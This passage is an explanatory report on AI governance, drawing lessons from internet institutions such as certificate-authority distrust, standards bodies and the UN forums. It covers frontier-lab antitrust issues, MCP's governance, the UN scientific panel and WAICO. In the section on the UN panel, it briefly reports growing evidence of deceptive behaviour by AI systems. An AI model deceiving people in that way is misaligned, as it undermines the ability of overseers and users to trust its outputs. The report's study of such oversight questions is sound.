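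Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is talking to other possible evaluators. It says evaluators should have expertise and should not hold shares in the company. Those are sensible rules, but Anthropic still chooses the evaluators and sets the terms of their access. Network operators had more independence than these evaluators do, because any operator who thought Pakistan Telecom was wrong could drop its routes that afternoon without its consent.

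## Does the model work when a few companies dominate?

Anyone may use the internet's standards for free, but a few companies now provide much of the infrastructure and software that relies on them. In 2025 Amazon, Microsoft and Google took a little over 60% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure, the computers that other companies rent to run their services. Google's Chrome accounted for roughly two-thirds of web browsing. About a fifth of all websites used Cloudflare, which delivers their pages and shields them from attacks. The multistakeholder model didn't prevent this concentration, though in one case concentration gave it a way to make companies follow the rules, which it usually lacks.

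### Why open standards did not keep services dispersed

In *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (RFC 9518), Nottingham argues that bodies like the IETF can do little about market concentration, because most of its causes aren't technical. The document appears in the same series as the IETF's standards but gives only Nottingham's views. Nottingham uses "centralization" for any case where one company or a small group can observe, control or charge for something that internet users need.

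Email shows that a few companies can come to dominate even under a completely open standard. Anyone may set up a mail server, and the protocol lets it exchange messages with every other server. But spam made running one much harder, so most people handed the job to specialists. The biggest providers also apply their own filters. If one of them marks a small server's messages as spam, the server's operator loses contact with a large share of its correspondents and has hardly anyone to appeal to.

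XMPP, an open chat protocol, lets users of different services talk to each other, but only if both operators allow it. Many of the largest operators didn't, because they wanted to keep their users to themselves. A network that abandons TCP/IP loses its connection to the rest of the internet, but a big chat service may gain customers by shutting out its rivals.

Nottingham thinks refusing to standardise a design that favours big companies wouldn't help much either, since almost every existing protocol can carry a service that one company controls. But he thinks engineers can make it easier to switch providers, write standards for functions that are still proprietary, and use encryption to limit what middlemen can see. His blog post about the document, *What Can Internet Standards Do About Centralisation?* (2023), compares standards bodies to regulators, although nobody has to obey a standards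 body.

Nottingham therefore turns to governments. A law can require a dominant chat service to connect with its rivals, and engineers can write the standard it has to use. This is a considerable concession from someone who values the IETF's independence. It also requires competition authorities to trust the IETF, and they are unlikely to listen if they think big technology companies control it. Nottingham says the cost of taking part already favours those companies, which fits the earlier finding that a tenth of contributors wrote up to 42% of drafts.

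### How browser makers remove a certificate authority

Some parts of the internet need a central point. Nottingham's examples include the root zone and the system a browser uses to check whether it has reached a bank's real website or an impostor's copy.

The bank's site proves its identity with a certificate, a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to the bank's domain. A company called a certificate authority checks who controls the domain and signs the statement. The browser comes with a list of authorities it trusts, known as a root store, and shows the user a warning if it can't trace the certificate back to one of them. Public websites therefore have almost no reason to buy certificates from an authority that isn't on the main browsers' lists.

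One careless certificate authority can endanger users of any website, because any trusted authority can normally vouch for any domain. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google's sites that was used to spy on Gmail users in Iran. Browser makers removed DigiNotar within days of learning about the false certificates, even though the Dutch government relied on the company, and it was bankrupt by the end of September.

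Later cases involved less dramatic failures:

| Authority | Grounds | What browser makers did |
|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | False certificates after a break-in | Google, Mozilla and Microsoft withdrew trust in August and September 2011 |
| Symantec | Repeated improper issuance of certificates | Chrome phased out its old certificates between April and October 2018 |
| Entrust | Years of compliance failures, including very late cancellation of faulty certificates | Chrome, Apple and Mozilla rejected certificates issued after cut-off dates of 11, 15 and 30 November 2024 |
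| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock | A pattern of problems over the previous year | Chrome rejected new certificates issued after 31 July 2025 |
| Firmaprofesional | Certificates that broke a Chrome rule on keeping website certificates separate from other kinds | Chrome set a cut-off of 30 September 2026 |

Symantec was one of the world's largest certificate authorities. AppViewX's *How Does Google Chrome Make The Decision To Distrust A Certificate Authority* attributes its removal to multiple improperly issued certificates. Symantec disputed how many there were, but it sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, before the phase-out was complete.

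By the time it acted against Entrust, Google had found a way to punish a certificate authority without breaking its customers' websites. New certificates go into public logs, which return a signed timestamp. *Google cuts ties with Entrust in Chrome over trust issues* (2024) explains that Chrome checked this timestamp and rejected only certificates dated after a cut-off, so existing ones kept working. Google first set the cut-off at 31 October 2024 and later moved it to 11 November, according to Sectigo's *Google to distrust Entrust SSL/TLS certificates* (2024). Sectigo, a rival authority, used the same page to invite Entrust's customers to get in touch, and bought Entrust's public certificate business a few months later.

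The timestamp also protects the browser maker. If Chrome suddenly blocked thousands of working sites, many users would blame Chrome and try another browser. A cut-off date mostly hurts the authority, which can no longer sell certificates that work, and gives website owners time to switch to another authority.

The threat alone can now change behaviour. According to an incident report on a public bug tracker run by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, Chrome contacted Firmaprofesional on 10 July 2026 about six certificates that broke its rules. Firmaprofesional found a seventh, chose not to ask for an exemption, and said it would request the removal of its own root.

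Browser makers have this power because there are few of them and every website needs to reach their users. No treaty or statute grants it. If the browser market consisted of 500 small companies, a certificate authority that lost the trust of a dozen could probably ignore them.

### Who checks the browser makers?

Browser makers and certificate authorities write common rules, called the Baseline Requirements, in the CA/Browser Forum. The rules cover matters such as how an authority verifies a domain and protects its keys. A proposal passes only if two-thirds of the voting authorities and a majority of the voting browser makers support it, so on paper neither side can impose rules on the other.

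In practice, the browser makers can impose a rule without winning a vote in the forum. In 2019 the forum voted on limiting certificates to about 13 months. The browser makers supported the proposal, but it failed because too few certificate authorities did. A few months later Apple announced that its software would reject new certificates that lasted longer than that, and the authorities had to comply. The forum gives the authorities a real part in writing the rules, but they can't veto a browser maker's decision about which certificates to accept.

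Google's criteria for certificate authorities leave it plenty of discretion. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, its notice about Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, says that an authority must provide value to Chrome's users that exceeds the risk of keeping it, and Google judges both. Google also sets terms for authorities that have done nothing wrong. From 15 September 2027, each may have at most two active roots for website certificates in Chrome's store, so DigiCert planned to move its customers to new roots in November 2026.

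There are some checks on Google's decisions. Google publishes its reasons and invites comments on proposals, and its *Moving Forward, Together* says feedback from certificate authorities helped shape an earlier plan to limit how long a root could stay in the store. Users and companies can still choose to trust a rejected authority on their own machines, according to Google's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*. Google's decisions also don't apply to Chrome on iPhones, because Apple doesn't let the browser use its own root store there, according to Chromium's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Governments can also step in, and a 2024 European Union law requires browsers to recognise a class of certificates from authorities that member states supervise.

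But a rejected certificate authority has nothing like ICANN's Independent Review Process, weak as that is. Google also runs a certificate authority, so it judges its own competitors. The system seems to have worked because the grounds for removal have mostly been public and hard to dispute. *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI*, a commentary on the 2025 removals, blames authorities for repeatedly failing to learn the same lesson and expresses little surprise at Google's decision. A browser maker that removed an authority for commercial or political reasons would be much harder to stop.

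Nottingham thinks this kind of governance suits "very limited functions" and is open to capture by the industry it governs. With certificates, the greater danger may be capture by the companies that enforce the rules.

### Few developers, one table

Frontier AI is at least as concentrated. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI are the main American developers, and adding Meta and the leading Chinese companies brings the total to perhaps ten. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, so other developers can soon do much of what the leaders can.

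The cost of computing helps keep the group small. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on data centres. About every three hours, they spent as much as ICANN's draft budget for a year.

A small group is easier to bring together. Four developers have six relationships to manage, while forty would have 780. Four can also meet in one room, and if one breaks a promise, the others have only a few suspects. The internet's security groups found it far easier to get help from a hundred or so registries than from millions of computer owners.

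But a small group can also dominate an institution it joins. If four companies have nearly all the relevant models, data and experts, the other participants depend on them for information. The companies could easily fund the whole institution, and if one of them withdrew, a large part of the industry would no longer be covered, whereas ICANN could lose any single registrar without much trouble.

The browser makers fit neither description exactly, because they police another industry. Google loses little when Entrust goes out of the certificate business. Frontier developers in an AI body of their own would be policing themselves, so the right comparison would be a forum of certificate authorities with no browser makers in it.

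The companies best placed to act like browsers are mainly the big cloud providers, which AI developers need to train their models or reach their customers. A cloud company could refuse to host a model whose developer hadn't allowed an outside safety test. However, Google is a frontier developer, Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, so these companies would be enforcing rules against their own businesses or companies they partly own. They also couldn't enforce much against a developer that owned its data centres, or against people who had already downloaded a model's weights.

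### May competitors agree to slow down?

Even if all the frontier developers wanted to cooperate, American competition law might not let them. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, regardless of any benefits. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

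Felstead (2025) warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the threat of such cases could deter even useful cooperation, including joint safety tests and information sharing. The question became practical on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

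Amodei had anticipated the legal problem. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports his view that the government should mediate or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption. His policy chief then said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

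On 18 September, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four companies in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, which would make the subscriptions worth less. They want triple damages and a court order to end the alleged agreement. Stan (2026) points out in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked emails or secret witnesses. The complaint doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

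The plaintiffs also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence against the companies. They argue that if he thought a waiver was necessary, the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one showed intent. Other executives can see from this that publicly asking whether a safety agreement is legal can be used as evidence that it is illegal. A court may still decide that several people agreeing with an essay isn't a contract or a conspiracy.

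*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Browser makers already act separately against bad certificate authorities. Google, Apple and Mozilla each dropped Entrust under their own rules and on their own dates, and a joint decision might have looked like an illegal boycott. But a browser maker loses little by acting alone, whereas an AI developer that slows down alone may fall behind. In July 2026, senior staff at several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort.

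The government has shown little interest in helping. President Trump rejected calls for regulation. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In October, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the administration called the request for an exemption "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Some senators had been more open to the idea and sought earlier in the year to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

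Critics of the companies share the administration's suspicion. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse, but they accept that safety talks should happen and propose a structure for them.

Most antitrust experts seem to think an exemption is unnecessary. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of them whether an agreement to slow the release of new AI capabilities deserved special protection. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the Chamber's report, found that most opposed a formal exemption but many wanted guidance from the agencies, such as a letter saying whether the Justice Department would challenge a particular plan. This is weak evidence of what the profession thinks, because the Chamber didn't name the people it quoted or say how many had answered, but their reasons are still useful.

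One expert recalled a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that kept competitors out. Another cited *National Society of Professional Engineers*, a 1978 case in which engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept safety as an excuse for suppressing competition. An agreement to delay better AI models would face much the same objection. A third expert thought the developers had already shown that they don't put safety first, and preferred regulation in advance.

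Competition law leaves companies more room to cooperate on narrower work. Miller, a competition lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law offers several routes with different degrees of protection. One of the Chamber's experts suggested a standard-setting organisation. Such a body could agree on how to test whether a model helps people make weapons, and each company could then decide what to do about its results. Companies have less room to agree that nobody will release a better model before June, but they wouldn't need such an agreement if a legislature imposed the delay.

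### An "IETF for AI"

Mallik Tatipamula of Ericsson and Vint Cerf, the internet pioneer who is now a vice president of Google, call for a standards body of this kind in *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?* (Communications of the ACM). They complain that "a handful of big-tech companies" control AI and that its systems are splitting into incompatible groups. They want an "IETF for AI" to write common protocols, and neutral registries to manage identifiers for models and agents.

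The case for common protocols is good. An earlier column in Communications of the ACM gives the example of a language model that hands a calculation to the mathematical program MATLAB through a special interface. Without a standard, every developer has to build a separate connection to every tool. Ten models and a thousand tools could need 10,000 connections. With one protocol, each model and each tool needs to support it only once, for a total of 1,010 implementations. Small companies would benefit most because they can't afford to build so many separate connections.

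The IETF has already started work on standards for AI agents. Its post *Agentic AI communications* (2026) set out to identify which ones are needed, so a completely new body might duplicate the IETF's work, as Huawei's plan at the ITU would have done.

Common protocols would do much less to keep a few companies from dominating. Email and chat had open protocols, and a few providers came to dominate them anyway. Tatipamula and Cerf credit neutral governance with creating global trust in the internet, which may be right, but Google and Amazon also grew enormous under it. If agents from different developers can communicate, customers may find it easier to switch, but training a frontier model would still cost as much as before.

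Following a standard can also mean giving something up, as in a current IETF project. *IETF setting standards for AI preferences* (Nottingham, 2025) describes a working group on how publishers can state whether AI developers may use their content. The IETF takes no position on whether developers legally need permission. Its standard can make publishers' wishes machine-readable, but a developer that ignores them loses no connections and may get more training data. Whether those wishes are respected will depend on whether the largest developers choose to follow them or are forced to by courts and legislators.

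The proposed registries could also depend on a few large companies. A list of agent identifiers only has an effect if somebody turns away agents that aren't on it, just as the list of trusted authorities matters only because browsers check it. Websites and cloud companies could do the checking, and if the biggest ones did, most developers would probably register. Those companies would then have a lot of power over who could run an agent, whatever the registry's own rules were. Google could be both a developer whose agents are checked and a company that does the checking, since it builds frontier models, runs one of the largest clouds and makes the most widely used browser.

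## Which bodies now do this work for AI?

Most of the internet's institutions have rough counterparts for AI, most of them created in 2023 or later. A private foundation oversees the main protocols for AI agents. The UN opened a forum and a scientific panel in 2026, and several governments run institutes that test models. No international body can yet give orders to a frontier developer.

| Function | Who does it for AI | What they can do | Main gap |
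|---|---|---|---|
| Technical standards | Agentic AI Foundation; also the IETF, ISO, IEC, ITU and national bodies | Publish standards that companies may adopt | Eight companies run the foundation |
| Discussion | UN Global Dialogue, AI summits, IGF | Bring people together and publish summaries | Nobody has to act on the results |
| Scientific assessment | UN panel of 40 experts; International AI Safety Report | Review existing research | No right to see companies' private evidence |
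| Testing | Government institutes, private evaluators | Test models that they can get access to | No international right of access |
| Binding rules | National governments and the European Union | Fine or restrict companies within their jurisdiction | No body covers every developer |
| Checking that rival states show restraint | Nobody | – | The whole function |

### Standards for AI agents

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI agents to use outside tools and data, in November 2024. Competitors quickly adopted it, including OpenAI in March 2025. By February 2026 there were about 70,000 MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. Bucknall and colleagues note in their October 2026 paper that the internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of hosts.

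In December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which it founded with OpenAI, Google and other companies. The AAIF is part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. The AAIF now looks after six projects, including Agent2Agent, a protocol from Google that lets agents work with each other.

| | IETF | Agentic AI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Members | None; anyone may take part | Mostly companies, in four tiers |
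| Money | The Internet Society, sponsors and meeting fees | Membership fees; a higher fee brings more say |
| Who chooses the leaders | A committee drawn by lot from active contributors | The eight top members appoint one each; the next tier shares one board seat |
| Who can block a change | Anyone whose technical objection the group can't answer | Three founding companies can veto some changes for three years |
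| How contributors can remove a leader | A petition and a second committee drawn by lot | They can't |

The eight platinum members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each appoints one person to the Governing Board, which controls the budget and reviews proposals for new projects, and one to the Technical Committee, which has no other members. The gold members share the ninth and last board seat, and the silver and associate members have none.

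The charter caps the top tier at eight members, so a ninth company can't join just by paying. During the foundation's first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to the charter, including a higher cap, and the admission of new projects. They have this right because they contributed the first projects.

Control of MCP itself is even tighter. Two lead maintainers have the final say for life, and only they may propose changes to the project's governance rules. Anyone can contribute, but everyone in MCP's leadership works for one of the eight companies. One of the lead maintainers also chairs the AAIF's Technical Committee.

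Bucknall and colleagues worry that the lead maintainers could favour their employers' products or refuse a security feature that an employer disliked, and that contributors would have no way to remove them. They don't accuse anyone of doing this. There is a decent case for the arrangement, since a small group can keep a fast-growing protocol coherent and may be able to impose security from the top, which the IETF could not do with HTTPS. But the three-year veto is the only temporary part of the rules, and other Linux Foundation projects manage with less concentrated control. The foundation behind PyTorch, a popular tool for building AI models, gives seats to its lower tiers, and PyTorch's core maintainers can remove their lead maintainer by a supermajority.

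Developers who dislike MCP's direction can copy the code and start a rival. But few tools would support the rival at first, and many of the companies that could back it already belong to the AAIF. The same network effect kept TCP/IP in place, but MCP became entrenched in under two years, while a handful of people still controlled it.

Speed matters for security too. The internet's designers gave security a low priority because they trusted one another, and engineers have been dealing with the resulting problems ever since. Bucknall and colleagues see the conditions for a similar problem in MCP, though they haven't shown that one has already built up. They suggest, for instance, that the standard software kits warn users when an agent connects to an unverified server, as browsers do with unencrypted websites.

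The formal standards bodies have played a smaller part so far. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, run a joint committee on AI. The ITU published requirements for AI agents in March 2025, and its members agreed in Doha to support more AI standards. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on agent standards in 2026, partly to cement "U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". Companies can ignore all these standards unless a law or a contract refers to them. Bucknall and colleagues advise governments to work with the industry's protocols, as NIST is doing, because faster projects may overtake anyone who waits for the formal process.

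### Discussion at the UN and at the summits

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is AI's closest equivalent to the IGF. The General Assembly created it by consensus on 26 August 2025, and it first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries took part, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers and people from more than 1,000 companies, civil society groups and other organisations.

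Everyone could attend the dialogue, but governments had more time to speak. According to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, governments had a two-hour plenary on the first morning, and the other groups then had one hour. Smaller sessions followed on four themes: the social and economic effects of AI, the gap between countries with and without AI, safety, and human rights. Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* reports that the organisers had invited states and other groups to volunteer to chair these sessions.

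The delegations didn't agree on what problem they were there to solve. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars published on EJIL: Talk!, compares their statements. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to respect international human rights law, but the statements from Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights. Many speakers called for coordination but said very little about which forum should stop AI from endangering peace or security. They repeatedly raised access to the technology, and the scholars think the UN could get real commitments there. Access is a sensible priority for governments without chips, data or engineers, much as the cost of international circuits was for many countries at the World Summit.

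The meeting's main product was a summary by its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four areas where they saw views converging:

- AI has great promise, but countries need the capacity to develop and govern it as well as access to it.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills determine who benefits.
- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage.
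- "No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone", and the UN is a good place to bring them together.

Few governments would object to the first three. None of the four tells a developer to do anything differently.

Five civil society coalitions published their own account in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They welcomed the Dialogue but found few opportunities to engage governments directly, and thought the organisers had not heard enough from women and Indigenous peoples. Some of their requests were basic, such as help with visas, confirmation for people on the speakers' list, and two weeks' notice of changes to a panel. They also wanted the summary to list uses of AI that deserve a ban or a moratorium, such as biometric mass surveillance and systems that make biological or nuclear weapons easier to build, but the four areas of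 convergence contain no such list.

The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will co-chair the second Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The coalitions urged them to attend the December IGF in Nairobi first and use it to develop the agenda. The IGF has consulted a wide range of people for twenty years.

A separate series of summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. There the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration about the risks of the most capable models. Later summits took place in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Switzerland will host the next one in Geneva in 2027, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

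Each host shapes its summit's agenda, and the names show the emphasis moving away from danger. Bletchley was an "AI Safety Summit", Paris an "AI Action Summit" and New Delhi an "AI Impact Summit". In Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, a bigger commitment than the UN Dialogue has got from developers. But the promises were voluntary, and no summit can punish a company for breaking one. The summits have had more lasting effects through the scientific report and the network of testing institutes that grew out of them.

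### Two scientific reports, one chair

The General Assembly created a scientific panel in the same resolution as the Dialogue. Its 40 members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* reports that the UN selected them from more than 2,600 candidates. The panel has to publish an annual summary of existing research. Its terms of reference, quoted in CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, require the summary to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can explain a danger but isn't supposed to tell governments which law to pass.

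The appointments were more contested than the resolution. The United States asked for a recorded vote on the Secretary-General's list of members, and the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to a UN account of the meeting. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said had close links to Russian state institutions and helped to manage a state-owned bank. Britain urged the panel's members to agree on and publish rules for handling evidence and disagreements.

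The members' terms began on 12 February 2026, and they finished a report in under five months. UN Secretary-General António Guterres introduced it on 1 July with the panel's co-chairs, Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Philippine journalist Maria Ressa (UN, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). They presented it to the Dialogue five days later.

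The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) described its report as preliminary. According to eWeek, the report's starkest conclusion was that nobody can currently guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm. This conclusion is about missing evidence and is weaker than a prediction of catastrophe. Bengio said AI's capabilities are "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt", and pointed to growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems. The civil society coalitions also cite the panel's doubts about whether existing liability law can hold multinational companies responsible for harm from their AI products.

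This work overlaps with the scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) reviewed the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI with help from more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated an adviser, but the experts controlled the content. Bengio chairs that project too. Having the same chair should help the teams avoid duplicating work, but it makes each report a weaker check on the other.

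Both groups depend on what companies and researchers choose to publish. The UN panel has wider political backing than METR, but the General Assembly gave it no right to demand internal documents like those METR read at Anthropic.

### Government testing

At the time of the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States announced institutes for testing advanced AI, and other governments followed. In November 2024 the institutes formed an international network in San Francisco. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China, whose companies build some of the most capable models, was not among them.

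The member institutes compare test methods and have run joint exercises, including some on AI agents. This work is useful because two laboratories can get different results from the same model if they phrase the questions differently or give it different tools. If the institutes agreed on a method, a developer could test a model once and several governments could interpret the result.

The network can't require a developer to hand over a model or delay its release. Those powers depend on each member's own laws, and the institutes relied mainly on voluntary agreements with companies when they started. Some of these bodies have also dropped the word "safety" from their names. In 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes,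 now has "measurement, evaluation and science" in its title. The new names fit the technical work well enough, but the changes also show how exposed these bodies are to a change of government.

Private evaluators such as METR fill part of the gap, but they too depend on access that the companies grant.

### What the United States and China want

The United States, home to most frontier developers, is the strongest opponent of global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios flatly rejected it in New Delhi in February 2026. The American delegate took the same position during the UN vote on the panel, calling both the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

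Neither body can regulate anything, so the objection exaggerates what they do. It makes more sense as a precaution. States have argued for twenty years over the promise of enhanced cooperation made at Tunis, and American officials may expect the Dialogue to lead to similar claims, even if it looks harmless. But two days of speeches in Geneva are far from a treaty, and Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, finds no discussion at the UN of a treaty to regulate AI.

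AI still has some governance even when global governance is rejected. Companies write the protocols through a foundation that American firms dominate, and American law covers those firms and their chips. This resembles how the internet was governed before 2016, except that the US government has not promised to give up its role in governing AI.

China proposes an intergovernmental organisation instead. On 16 July 2026, ten days after the UN Dialogue opened, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered there. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Guterres attended the ceremony. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia,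 Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries among the signatories.

WAICO is fully multilateral. Magliveras explains that a Council of all member states will make its decisions, and that its only other organ will be a Secretariat. The Council needs a quorum of two-thirds of its members. It tries to reach consensus, but if that fails, it can decide by two-thirds of those voting. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and if all 26 voted, 18 votes would be enough. Companies may give money if the Council approves, but they get no vote.

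Its tasks are mostly about development. The organisation is to match members that need AI with members that can supply it, train people, support open-source work, and bring national strategies, rules and technical standards closer together. It covers only civilian AI. Magliveras thinks it might eventually produce binding rules, but none of the functions he lists gives it power over a company.

Five more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). China ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to 北京日报's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported four days later that China was the first of the then 38 founding members to ratify, and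 that preparations for full operations were continuing. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so it still needed two more.

That low threshold would let WAICO open quickly, but it could begin with very few members. Magliveras worries that with three members, two could meet and one could carry a decision. This slightly overstates the danger, because if both voted, a two-thirds majority would require both votes. But he is right that an organisation of three would hardly be a world organisation.

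The United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia and every member of the European Union are missing from WAICO, according to Ludovika, a Hungarian university's site. China is therefore the only state in WAICO with companies near the frontier, which gives it great influence over what the organisation can offer. That may not put off countries that mainly want access. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, thinks China may look like the more predictable partner because American policy keeps changing, citing a brief period when foreigners' access to Anthropic's models required export licences. It also doubts that WAICO's announcements will lead to concrete projects.

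Many governments don't want to choose between these bodies. Brazil signed both the Bletchley declaration and the WAICO agreement, and Kenya is a founding member of both the testing network and WAICO. Joining several takes little effort and lets such countries keep their options open while it is unclear which bodies will matter.

### The work that nobody does

The largest gap is authority over developers in more than one country. The European Union comes closest to having it. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever its offices are, and the fine for breaking the rules on such models can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. But the EU makes these rules alone, and a developer in California or Hangzhou can in principle avoid them by staying out of the European market. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in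 September 2024, binds only states that ratify it. It also excludes national defence and lets its parties exempt activities that protect their national security.

Almost no body covers military AI. WAICO and the EU's AI Act both exclude it, and the UN General Assembly has passed only non-binding resolutions on it. No one verifies restraint between the United States and China either, though the models of an AI race suggested that neither would hold back without such verification. The testing network has no Chinese founding member and WAICO has no American one, so neither is well placed to take on that role.

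AI also has no worldwide counterpart to the mailing lists that engineers used to sort out the YouTube hijacking. A developer that discovered a dangerous flaw shared by several companies' models could call its own government and the competitors it knows, but whether a laboratory in a distant country heard in time would depend on personal contacts.

Suppose a developer in one country announced it was about to train a model that another country's government considered reckless. That government could ban the product at home, withhold chips if it supplied any, and ask its own institute to test the model after release. If the developer went ahead, the government could also raise the matter in New York in May.

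## Should AI have one central body, many, or a mix?

Some governments want an international body that can do more than hear complaints. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for compulsory testing of frontier models before release, as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). They also asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI passed agreed thresholds. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Two months later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to agree within a year on a multilateral framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

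In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) weighed six considerations to see what the history of treaties and international organisations suggests about a central body for AI. They define centralisation as putting a set of AI issues under one global institution, and their main examples are intergovernmental institutions such as the World Trade Organization (WTO).

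### Six considerations and the internet's record

A central body has political power that scattered ones lack. The WTO has so much that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. No body has such authority over the environment, and the treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged the use of gases that heat the climate. Cihon and colleagues count the internet among the scattered cases and note that the IGF has no mandate even to consolidate principles. But ICANN could stop a billion-dollar sale because it controlled one list that companies needed. This suggests that a body can be strong without covering a whole field.

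The internet's history supports their next argument, that one body is cheaper to take part in than many. The UN working group found in 2005 that many countries struggled to afford the meetings where others made internet policy. AI has the same problem. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025) cites a UN report he helped research, which found that seven rich countries took part in all the major AI initiatives it examined and more than a hundred states took part in none. But a single venue doesn't guarantee anyone a say. Companies and civil society groups needed only one trip to attend the ITU's Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha in November 2026, yet they had few chances to speak there.

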